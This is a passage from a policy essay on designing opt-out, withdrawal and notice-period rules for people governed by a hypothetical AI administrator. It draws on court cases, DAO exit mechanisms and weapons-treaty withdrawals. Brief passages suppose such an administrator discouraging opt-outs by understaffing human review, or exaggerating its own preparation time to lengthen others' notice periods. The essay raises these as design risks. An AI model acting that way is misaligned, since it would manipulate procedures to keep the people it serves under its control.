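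Property makes a usable opt-out difficult to provide. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled men who joined another church. They had worked for the colony for years and asked for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused because they had agreed that everything belonged to the colony. One judge dissented because he thought that religious freedom includes the freedom to change religion, and that the colony's rule made this almost impossible for a man who would leave with nothing.

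An AI administrator would control some of the costs of refusing it. It might hold a person's medical history, professional licences and payment record, and if that person switched to a human official, the official might have none of these records. That would be one of Barry's illegitimate costs. The administrator can remove it, without interfering in anyone's community, by giving the official the records in a usable form.

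Knowledge is easy to provide by comparison. People need to know that a machine decided, that they can refuse, and roughly what will happen if they do. A sentence in the decision notice informs them much better than a clause in the terms of service. Some people will need to ask somebody other than the administrator, particularly if a husband or an elder reads their messages.

Children cannot make the choice themselves, and Kukathas and Okin disagree most sharply about them. Kukathas is willing to let parents raise children in ways that leave them badly prepared for life elsewhere, while Okin thinks a right that people acquire at eighteen is worth little if their upbringing has left them unable to use it. The GDPR's recitals advise against significant automated decisions about children. Parents will still sometimes opt out on a child's behalf, perhaps from automated health screening. Such a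 choice should lapse when the child grows up, and should not prevent treatment that a human doctor thinks urgent.

People who opt out also need somewhere to go. Kukathas held that the freedom to leave a community depends on a wider society that will accept those who leave. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country but no general right to enter another. The problem is worse under an administrator that covers the whole world, because there is no wider society outside it. Anyone who opts out then needs a channel run by people within the same system, and the administrator has to keep that channel open.

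### Lazar's case against relying on exit

Even if everyone could leave easily, those who stay would not necessarily have accepted the system. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) gives three reasons to reject the claim that platforms and other algorithmic intermediaries may govern as they like because users can go elsewhere.

Other people's choices can make a refusal pointless. If enough people agree to something, a person who refuses may gain nothing by it and lose the benefits of agreeing. If that person later consents, their consent shows only that they preferred some benefit to none.

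An opt-out can remain available but become expensive to use, as car insurance shows. Suppose five drivers cost their insurer $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year, and the insurer cannot tell them apart, so each pays the average of $600. It then offers to let an AI monitor their driving and charge them what they actually cost. The $200 and $400 drivers accept. The average for the remaining three rises to $800, so the $600 driver accepts too. That raises the average to $900, so the $800 driver accepts, leaving only the $1,000 driver unmonitored. Anyone who refuses monitoring on principle now pays $1,000, which is $800 a year extra for the most careful driver. Keeping the opt-out usable would require a rule that the insurer may not treat refusal as a sign of risk, and the careful drivers who accepted monitoring would have to pay part of the cost.

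Lazar also argues that staying in a system confers authority on it only if there is a reasonable alternative. Leaving every algorithmic system would be too great a sacrifice for most people, so the alternative has to be another system that does the same job. If both are awful, choosing one confers authority on neither. If the other one is good, somebody still had to work out what good algorithmic government is, which the appeal to exit was supposed to make unnecessary. The bad system would also be free-riding, because its supposed legitimacy would depend on a competitor's decent government.

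His remaining reason is that a ruler who tells people to take it or leave it does not treat them as equals, and that people do not govern themselves merely because they can leave. Lazar would rather base authority on people's ability to resist, meaning to challenge rules and institutions without great personal sacrifice. If people can do this and mostly choose not to, that is some evidence that they endorse the arrangement.

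These arguments seem right about what gives a system authority, but exit still has value. A woman who escapes an abusive administrator is better off even if her leaving gives no one legitimacy. Lazar also accepts that effective government needs some central authority and that easy exit can undermine it. Resistance needs its own limits where one person could do catastrophic harm. People should be free to campaign against the pathogen ban, but not to break it in protest.

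*Effective Voice* (2020), a study of online communities that builds on Hirschman, points out that people who leave a community in disgust often stay on the platform that hosts it. Their exit then puts little pressure on the platform, which learns something about them and can sell more accurate advertising. An administrator that ran many communities could be just as indifferent to people moving between them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), about people who campaigned to keep an AI model that its maker was retiring, adds that whether users can leave in practice depends on how difficult or expensive it is to switch and how far the service has locked them in.

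Lazar's account of how software governs is especially useful to designers. He argues that people inside a software system can do only what somebody has made possible. In the physical world, they can do whatever nobody prevents, so they can refuse an official's order or walk out of the office even if the law forbids it. His extreme case is "Pre-Emptopolis", an imaginary place where software makes it impossible to break a rule and people can resist only in ways the rulers have provided. A legislature can grant an opt-out in a sentence, but under an administrator like this, nobody can use it until somebody builds it, tests it and pays people to answer requests.

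An opt-out is most likely to fail for lack of paid staff to answer requests. Suppose an administrator makes a billion significant decisions a year, people ask for a human in 1% of them, and each case takes half an hour. Those cases would take five million hours, or about 2,800 full-time reviewers, which any large state could afford. But if the rate rises to 2% and nobody hires more reviewers, ten million cases are left over at the end of the year, and the next person to opt out waits a year for an answer. An administrator could therefore discourage opt-outs by understaffing reviews, without refusing any requests.

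The reviewers also have to be willing to overturn the machine's decisions. A simple way to check is to include cases with a deliberate error and count how many the reviewers correct. If they correct only three out of a hundred, people who opt out are in effect still getting the machine's decision.

### Exits written into software

Some organisations let members leave without anyone's cooperation, so no official can refuse or delay an exit. These organisations run on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep without a central owner. Their rules are smart contracts, which are agreements written as programs that run automatically. *Farewell to Westphalia* presents this technology as a way for people to govern together without a central authority.

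The best-known design is "ragequit", which MolochDAO, a fund that pays for software development, introduced in 2019. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that holds money and makes decisions through smart contracts.) Members own shares in a common treasury and vote on how to spend it. After a proposal passes, there is a seven-day grace period before it can be carried out, during which a member who did not vote for it can destroy their shares and take the corresponding part of the treasury. If there are 100 shares and $10 million in the treasury, a member with one share leaves with $100,000. Members who voted yes have to stay until the organisation has carried out the proposal, so nobody can approve an expense and then leave others to pay for it.

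This could be hard on the people who stay. If the proposal costs $2 million, each of the 100 shares bears $20,000 of it, but if half the shares leave, each remaining share bears $40,000. MolochDAO therefore cancels a proposal if more than two-thirds of the shares leave after members have voted for it. The form of payment also matters. Suppose the treasury held $4 million in cash and $6 million in loans that nobody could sell quickly, and the organisation paid leavers in cash. The owners of the first 40 shares to leave would take all the cash, so everyone would have a reason to leave before the others. Later versions avoid this by giving each leaver the same fraction of every kind of token the organisation holds.

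A generous exit payment also attracts people who join only to collect it. Nouns DAO's membership tokens sold for less than their share of its treasury. In 2023 it adopted a rule that let a large enough minority split off with a proportional share of the money, and traders bought tokens to collect the difference. That September, holders of more than half the tokens left, taking about $27 million. Dissenters got their money out, which the Hutterite colony's former members never did, but the rule also paid people who had no quarrel with the organisation. Nozick would not compensate people for dropping plans they made only for the sake of the payment. By similar reasoning, an organisation could pay in full only those who joined before the dispute began.

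The exit can itself be a weakness. In June 2016 an attacker found a bug in the part of an earlier organisation, The DAO, that let members split off with their money. The attacker triggered the withdrawal repeatedly before the program updated its records, moving about 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a splinter organisation. The rules froze money there for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to agree on a change to the blockchain itself that returned the money. Users who thought this was an abuse of power kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

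Ethereum limits how fast validators can leave, because mass departures could hurt people who stay. The network's security depends on validators, who deposit ether and lose some of it if they cheat. If they could all withdraw at once, the network would lose its protection, and a cheat might withdraw before being penalized. In September 2025 the limit was 256 ether every 6.4 minutes, or 57,600 a day. About 2.5 million ether was waiting to leave that month, so a validator at the back of the queue waited more than six weeks. Validators did not lose any ether by waiting, but they bore any fall in its price.

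A fixed window for leaving before a rule changes is therefore useful only if people can get out before it closes. A seven-day window would not have helped somebody in a six-week queue. Lido, a service that pools ether from people who want to earn validators' rewards, adopted a more flexible system in 2025. If the owners of 1% of the pooled ether lock up their tokens in protest at a change, the change is delayed by at least five days, and by up to 45 days as more people join. If the protest stays above 10% until the delay ends, no rule can change until the protesters have withdrawn their money. An AI administrator could copy this last protection, so that a new rule does not bind people who have asked to leave and are still waiting.

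Emergencies need some exception, because a week's public notice of a dangerous bug would also give thieves a week to exploit it. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a twelve-member council that can change its software immediately if nine members agree. An AI administrator will sometimes need to repair itself just as fast. It could still give people a period after an emergency change in which to leave on the old terms.

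Blockchain exits work well partly because money is easy to divide. A program can calculate a 1% share of a treasury, but not of a marriage or a neighbourhood. Some things, such as a stock of pathogens, should not be divided among the people who leave.

### Testing an opt-out

A designer can test an opt-out before anyone has to rely on it. It probably works if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

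1. Does the notice of every significant decision mention that a machine made it and explain how to refuse?
2. Can someone opt out in a few minutes, without a lawyer and without a relative finding out?
3. Do people who opt out pay the same price as before, and does the administrator ignore the refusal when it judges them?
4. Does a human answer before the decision has done its damage, even when twice as many people as usual opt out?
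5. Do reviewers correct most of the errors that testers plant?
6. Do harmless benefits continue during the review, and do dangerous goods stay where they are?
7. Do people's records and money go with them, in a form they can use?
8. Do the poor, the badly educated and people in closed communities opt out as often as others who have similar complaints?

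## Setting notice periods and grounds for withdrawal

Someone who opts out of an automated decision stays within the administrator's reach, so a mistaken opt-out can still be corrected. A state or large group that leaves altogether may soon be out of reach, so the rules for its departure have to settle which reasons count and how long it must wait. Governments have written such rules into treaties on dangerous weapons since 1963, and a few have used them.

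### The "extraordinary events" clause

Most of these treaties share a clause that goes back to the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The best-known version is Article X of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, lets a party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. The party must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council, and describe the events in its notice.

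This test is strict as written, but the word "decides" lets the state that wants to leave judge whether its reasons qualify. A quarrel about fishing should fail because it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and a fall in uranium exports should fail because it would hardly threaten a country's supreme interests. Other parties may think a state's reasons are bad, but the treaty doesn't let them reject its notice. The Security Council can act if it finds a threat to peace, unless a permanent member vetoes the action.

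The required statement is still useful because the other parties can learn from it what might change the departing party's mind. If a state is leaving because it suspects a neighbour of building a bomb, inspectors can check. If a region is leaving because its AI administrator keeps cutting off benefits by mistake, someone can try to fix the administrator.

Letting the administrator decide whether a party's grounds for withdrawal are good enough would make the requirement stricter, but it would be a poor rule when the complaint is about the administrator. If the departing party judges its own grounds instead, the requirement will stop hardly anyone who is determined to leave, so most of the protection for outsiders has to come from the notice period.

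### Notice periods in four treaties

The same clause appears with different notice periods. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, requires six months' notice. The nuclear ban treaty (United Nations, 2017), which goes further than the NPT by prohibiting nuclear weapons for everyone who joins, requires twelve. If a state is at war when the twelve months end, it stays bound until it is no longer in an armed conflict.

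UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the same right to withdraw from the ban on biological weapons, which has 189 parties. The notice there is three months, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study that surveys earlier treaties in order to design a new one. (The study also gives six months for the NPT, but Article X says three.)

| Treaty | Notice | Who must receive it | Withdrawals |
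|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | All parties and the Security Council | North Korea, disputed |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | All parties and the Security Council | None |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The other party | United States, 2002 |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | 12 months, or longer in wartime | UN Secretary-General | None |

These notice periods do not match the danger very closely. Three months is little time to develop and distribute a vaccine against an engineered pathogen. The older weapons treaties also require less notice than the default for treaties that only imply a right to leave. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) explain in *Exit Clauses* that this default is twelve months, although more than half of the treaties in one large sample depart from it. Governments presumably accept limits on their own defence more readily if they can drop them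 quickly.

The clause worked roughly as intended when the United States left the ABM Treaty. According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Bush argued that the treaty kept the government from protecting Americans against missiles from terrorists or rogue states. Russia called the decision a mistake and, the day after the withdrawal took effect, declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement on reducing nuclear warheads. Six months was probably enough warning in this case, because the first American interceptors were not in place until 2004.

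### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and early in 1993 the agency demanded access to two more sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would withdraw, citing that demand and a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. The notice was due to run out on 12 June, but on 11 June, after talks with American diplomats in New York, North Korea suspended the withdrawal. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

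That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993 and, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), that it therefore did not need to notify anyone again. On 12 February the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council for continued non-compliance, but the parties to the NPT issued no joint statement on whether it had left. Many still do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as a member in breach. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

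The one-day argument relies on the NPT having no rule about suspended notices. If the argument were sound, any state could let its notice run until the last day, suspend it, and keep the ability to leave at a day's notice for ever. An exit clause can easily close this gap by allowing a party to cancel its notice but not pause it, and by providing that time under a cancelled notice doesn't count towards a later one. The European Union's Court of Justice similarly held in 2018 that Britain could revoke its notice of leaving the EU only if it did so unconditionally.

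Extra notice protects outsiders only if they can use the time. In 1993 the notice period was useful because it set a deadline for talks that might otherwise have dragged on. It is less clear that proper notice would have helped in 2003. North Korea already had a reactor, spent fuel and a plant for extracting plutonium from it, and three more months would have lasted only until April. The rest of the world then had another three and a half years before the first nuclear test but failed to prevent it.

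### Iran's threat to leave

Iran is still a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). On 23 November 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said Iran had not decided whether to withdraw, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had earlier said the country might leave if military action against it resumed. Baghaei added that Iran consults Russia and China but makes its own decisions about national security.

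Ebrahim Azizi, chair of parliament's national security committee, said the same day that members had drafted and registered bills to leave the treaty, and that parliament would urgently pass one as soon as the leadership decided (Haqqin.az, *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО*, 2026). A fast vote would not shorten the three-month notice period, which starts when notice is given.

If Iran left the treaty, it would have little trouble meeting the wording of Article X, which requires extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described the United States as still waging war on Iran in October 2026.

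Another member of the committee, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, made a more troubling argument in September. According to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), he said that senior officials had ruled out a withdrawal. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even announcing or debating an exit could do Iran further harm. He was one legislator and did not speak for the government, but the incentive he described is real, because a state that gives honest notice also gives its enemies three months in which to attack.

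An exit clause could reduce this incentive by protecting parties that leave openly. For example, it could forbid any attack or new sanctions during the notice period as long as the departing party keeps admitting inspectors. Such a promise might not be worth much between rival states. A powerful administrator could keep it more easily, unless the departing party was afraid of the administrator itself.

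### Departures from the landmine convention

The most recent departures have been from the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. A state can leave on six months' notice if it fully explains its reasons, but if it is at war when the six months end, it has to wait until the war is over. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 and left that December. Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five were worried about Russia, which never joined the convention.

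Ukraine had more reason to want landmines than any of them, but a withdrawal could not take effect while it was at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several other parties objected.

A wartime rule like this one keeps states from dropping a ban just when they are most tempted to break it. But it also gives states that expect a war a reason to leave before it starts, and it lets an aggressor keep its victim bound by attacking it. These side effects are acceptable for a ban on engineered plagues, because a plague would kill people on every continent no matter who started the war. They are harder to accept for a weapon whose effects stay near the battlefield, so the wartime rule should probably apply only to the common core.

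The rules also need to cover suspension. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, required three months' notice to withdraw. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty. A notice period protects nobody if a party can stop complying at once by calling its departure a suspension. The simplest solution is to require the same notice for suspension and withdrawal.

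### Why allow withdrawal at all

The usual argument for allowing withdrawal, despite these cases, is that fewer states would join an agreement they could not leave. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the reasoning, drawing on Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) for the part about long notice periods. A withdrawal clause works as insurance because it lets a state leave if other members do or if circumstances change. A fairly long notice period also reassures the state that no other member can leave suddenly to take advantage of those still complying.

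This is a theoretical argument about what states should prefer, and it applies best to states that can refuse to join. People born under an AI administrator never had that choice, so an exit right cannot induce them to join, although it might make them less inclined to rebel.

States that leave a treaty also face consequences that are not written into it. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawal damages a state's relations with the other members in particular, so that they ratify fewer agreements with it afterwards. A party that needs its former partners for trade or medicine therefore has a reason to leave on good terms, but one that expects to become far more powerful than they are may not care about the damage.

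### Finke's design for an agreement on AI

Finke applies these lessons to an imagined agreement among the NATO states and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. Finke assumes that a few states outside the agreement have some ability to build advanced AI, though much less than the members do, and that no member can switch off another's computers, so the main penalty for cheating is a bad reputation.

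Most of the study concerns how the members should decide to raise the cap or end the agreement. Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether advanced AI has become safe to develop, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a member keeps to change its mind.
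- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

If members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, Finke would rank accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The grades are Finke's qualitative judgements.

| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
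| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leave the condition to be specified later | – | – | High | Medium |

Withdrawal after extraordinary events does badly on the most important criterion, because a state might leave when it feels threatened, which is little evidence that AI has become safe. Finke includes such a clause mostly as a safety valve. The main recommendation is a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after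 five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Members could withdraw individually on four months' notice. Finke derives this figure from a scenario in which an outside state gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but one company has finished a frontier data centre in about four. If members had to wait much longer than four months, the outsider could overtake them while they were still bound. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so it is fairly short but not unusual. The figure would need revising if construction got faster, or if members could reliably get advance warning of an outsider's data centre.

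Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The study cites the disputes over the NPT and ABM withdrawals, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The general point is sensible, because the clause is only needed to deal with such a state. But the naval treaty is an odd example, because after a minimum term of about 14 years, any one member could end it for everybody with two years' notice, and Japan gave that notice in 1934.

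Leaving out an exit clause also does not reliably keep members in. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause if all the parties consent, if they intended to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies it. It may also be able to leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up might qualify. But when North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN's Secretary-General replied that it could not unless every other party agreed, because the treaty has no exit clause. Drafters who want to rule out withdrawal should say so in the text.

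The advice makes sense for an AI-administered order only if it is limited to the common core of rules. Applying it to every rule would trap people whom the administrator was abusing.

### How long the notice has to be

The four-month figure protects a departing member from an outsider. It was not meant to answer how much warning everyone else needs about the departing member itself. That depends on how long they need to prepare, by stockpiling vaccines, say, or improving their defences against cyberattacks. Let *R* be that time in months, *N* the notice period and *B* the breakout time. A party that obeys the rules until its release will have the dangerous capability *N* + *B* months after announcing its departure, so the others are ready in time if

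*N* + *B* ≥ *R*.

If the breakout time is 4 months and the others need 12, the notice period has to be at least 8 months. Finke's 4-month notice period would leave them 4 months short, and the NPT's 3-month period would leave them 5 months short. The 12-month period in a draft AI agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would give them 4 months to spare.

The departing party may need a short notice period. If an outside rival will be ready in 4 months, the departing party wants a notice period of no more than 4 months, and less if it also has to build something before it can respond. No single notice period can suit both this party and a party that needs at least 8 months.

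The remaining parties can ease this conflict by preparing before anyone leaves. If they store enough vaccine and equipment to bring *R* down from 12 to 8, a 4-month notice is long enough. They could also raise the cap for every member once inspectors confirm that an outsider is building. Members would then keep up with the outsider without having to leave the agreement. This seems better than allowing shorter notice in emergencies, since every member would be tempted to declare an emergency.

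The estimates of *B* and *R* need some care. Suppose *R* is 12 months and experts think the breakout time is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 months. An 8-month notice period, based on the average, would be too short in one case out of three, while 10 months would cover all three. Breakout times also shrink as technology improves. If *B* is 12 months today and halves every two years, it will be 3 months after four years, and the notice needed will have risen from zero to 9 months. A treaty that fixes *N* permanently, as the NPT did in 1968, will slowly go out of date. It would be better to fix the formula and have somebody recalculate *N* every year or two.

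The administrator should not be the one to estimate *R*, because it could lengthen everyone's notice by claiming to need more time or by putting off preparations it ought to have made. *R* should therefore be the time that reasonable preparation would take, and the administrator should bear the risk of its own delay. The period should also be fixed on the day a party gives notice, so that new estimates cannot extend it.

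A harmless group should not have to wait on these grounds. If inspectors are satisfied that a farming community would need twenty years to build anything catastrophic, *B* is already far larger than *R*, and the community needs to wait only until property and records are sorted out.

### Why secret preparation defeats the formula

The formula assumes that work on the weapon starts when the notice period ends. A party that prepares in secret can do much of the work beforehand. Suppose it has finished 3 months of a 4-month project before it announces its departure. If it then stops work for the 8-month notice period, it will have the weapon 1 month after the period ends. The others will have had 9 months of warning instead of the 12 they need.

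But it has no strong reason to stop, because it is already breaking the rules. If it carries on in secret, it will have the weapon one month after the announcement, whether the notice period is eight months or eight years. If it finishes the weapon before announcing, as Bakhshayesh Ardestani recommended for Iran, the others get no warning.

A party may also break a treaty without ever giving notice of withdrawal. The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme while it was a member. Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. No state has ever given notice of leaving the convention, but that is poor evidence that its members have complied with it.

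When a party prepares to leave in secret, the others have no warning until inspectors notice the work. If the project takes four months and inspectors notice it after one, the others have three months to respond, so their standing preparations must be good enough to let them respond in that time. A longer notice period would not help them, and it might hurt, because a long and risky notice period gives a party more reason to prepare in secret. A designer with limited money should probably spend it on inspection and standing defences first, and treat notice as a rule for parties willing to leave honestly.

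Notice is still useful with those parties because it can trigger closer inspection, which makes it harder for a party that has announced its departure to begin secret work in the following months. Honest parties would have to put up with more intrusion just when they wanted less. Inspection should therefore be limited to the equipment that could cause a catastrophe, and not extend to the departing party's politics or its preparations for governing itself.

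### Quebec and the duty to negotiate

A treaty's agreed text sets out how each state can leave, but a group inside a state usually has no such procedure. Quebec held referendums on sovereignty in 1980, when 59.6% voted no, and in 1995, when the no side won by about one percentage point. After the second, the Canadian government asked the Supreme Court whether Quebec could decide on its own to leave.

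Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that Quebec could not secede unilaterally. Secession would require a constitutional amendment, and a vote by itself would have no legal effect, however large the majority. But the court also held that if a clear majority voted to leave in answer to a clear question, everyone involved would have a duty to negotiate. The rest of Canada could not deny Quebec's right to pursue independence, though Quebec could not dictate the terms. The negotiators would have to respect federalism, democracy, the rule of law and the protection of minorities.

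When Quebec voted on sovereignty in 1995, the Cree and the Inuit in the north of the province held their own referendums and voted overwhelmingly to stay in Canada. A region that leaves an AI administrator is likely to contain similar groups, and a region-wide vote to leave does not show that they want to leave.

The lawyer whom the court appointed to argue Quebec's side also invoked the right under international law of peoples to govern themselves. The court replied that this right allows unilateral secession for peoples under colonial rule or foreign occupation, and perhaps for a people shut out of any meaningful part in its own government. Quebecers were in none of these situations, since they had held the office of prime minister for most of the previous fifty years. People under an AI administrator that gave them no say would have a much stronger case.

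If a group might be dangerous, a duty to negotiate has a clear advantage over a notice period alone, because the parties can discuss before the group leaves what it will do with its laboratories and computers. A group with nothing to hide can offer inspections in return for an earlier exit date. Requiring a large majority to vote for withdrawal is no substitute for negotiation, since the size of the majority doesn't affect the risk of a laboratory leak.

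The ruling has two weaknesses as a model, since it defines neither a clear majority nor a clear question. The court left both to politicians, who disagreed at once. A federal law of 2000 gave the House of Commons the power to judge both, while Quebec passed its own law under which half the votes plus one is enough. An administrator with the same power as the House could find every question unclear. The rules should therefore set the wording and the required majority before anybody calls a vote.

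The court also set no deadline. Stalling could have hurt Canada's reputation with other governments, but an administrator that governs everyone would not face that pressure. The EU's treaty deals with this better. A member that gives notice has two years to negotiate its departure, and if there is no agreement by then, it leaves anyway unless all the members agree to an extension. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after three extensions. An AI-administered order could use the same default for everything outside the common core, so that an administrator that refused to negotiate would lose its authority over the group at the deadline.

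## What a departing party hands over and what still binds it

A group whose notice period has run out may still hold equipment that could kill millions of people. Governments faced this problem in December 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*, the three smaller states together had more than 3,000 strategic warheads, which could reach the United States, and at least 3,000 tactical ones for battlefield use.

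| State | Strategic warheads, 1991 | Tactical warheads, 1991 | Last warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 100 | 725 | November 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,410 | Uncertain | April 1995 |
| Ukraine | 1,900 | 2,275 | June 1996 |

Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, but its government could not fire it because Moscow kept the codes for arming and launching the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* describes an agreement of 30 December 1991 that put Russia in charge of all the weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could veto the use of the weapons while they remained on their soil. A veto probably would not have stopped a launch, since Moscow had the codes.

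The tactical weapons had reportedly all reached Russia by the end of 1992, but the strategic ones took longer. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". They also joined START, which required the United States and the Soviet Union each to cut their deployed strategic warheads from about 10,000 to under 6,000. Belarus joined the NPT in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994, although the Belarusian president later threatened twice to keep some weapons if NATO put its own in Poland.

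Ukraine bargained harder, claiming ownership of the warheads in 1993. That November its parliament offered to dismantle only 42% of them, which would have left it with about 1,100 strategic warheads. Russia and the United States rejected this. In January 1994 the three presidents agreed that all the warheads would go to Russia within seven years. Russia would dismantle them, dilute the uranium and return some of it as fuel for Ukraine's power stations, while the United States helped pay for the work. Ukrainian observers could watch the transfer. Ukraine joined the NPT on 5 December 1994, sent its last warhead to Russia in June 1996 and destroyed its last missile silo in 2001.

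Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were already independent when they negotiated the terms for giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. As a result, strategic warheads stayed in Ukraine for four and a half years while its politicians argued about whether to keep them. This was much less dangerous than it sounds because Moscow held the launch codes. A region that left an AI-administered order with engineered pathogens would be under no similar restraint, so it should hand them over before its release.

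### What Ukraine got in return

On the day Ukraine joined the NPT, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, published in the UN's treaty series as *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). They reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's borders, would not threaten or attack it, and would not use economic pressure to control it. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

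Mariana Budjeryn, who wrote a history of Ukraine's disarmament, says in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Giacomo, 2022) that only the consultation clause was new. The rest repeated promises the three powers had already made in the UN Charter and elsewhere. Ukraine's negotiators had wanted a binding treaty, or at least stated consequences for breaking the promises, and they knew they had gotten neither.

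Russian troops took over Crimea in March 2014. Ukraine invoked the consultation clause, and the signatories met in Paris on 5 March. The Russian foreign minister was in the city but did not attend. His ministry argued that Russia had given its assurances to Ukraine's legitimate government, not to the people who had taken power after what it called a coup. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country, and the war continues.

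The memorandum gave Ukraine almost no way to respond to a breach. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* points out that the only consequence the memorandum specified was an appeal to the UN Security Council, where every signatory except Ukraine has a veto. That provision covered only aggression involving nuclear weapons, so a conventional invasion did not trigger it.

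Many Ukrainians now think that giving up the weapons was a mistake. Guest (2022) argues in *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained* that Ukraine could not have used or maintained them. It lacked the codes, facilities for servicing warheads, and the money to build such facilities. The warheads were already eight years old and had a permitted life of about twelve. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador who helped negotiate the memorandum, told Averre (2026), in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin*, that NATO and the European Union would probably have received a nuclear Ukraine coldly.

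Budjeryn also thinks disarming was right, but for partly different reasons. She believes that Ukraine could have gained control of the weapons with some effort, but that they would have been a poor deterrent. The missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, which suited targets in America much better than targets in Russia, apart from distant ones such as Vladivostok. This argument is less convincing for the 44 strategic bombers in Ukraine, which did not have to fly their full range.

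Guest's technical case seems strong, but Ukraine still gave up something valuable. Russia and the United States badly wanted the warheads gone, which gave Ukraine bargaining power whether or not it could fire them. Once the last warhead had crossed the border, Ukraine had nothing comparable to offer. Guest concludes that the real loss was the chance to get firm guarantees. Budjeryn finds it hard to tell whether anyone would have given them.

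A region that an AI administrator asks to disarm would be in a worse position than Ukraine was when it agreed to give up its nuclear weapons in 1994. Russia received the weapons, promised not to attack and was the most likely attacker, but the United States and Britain signed the same document. An administrator that governs everyone would have all three of Russia's roles, and there might be no other power to sign.

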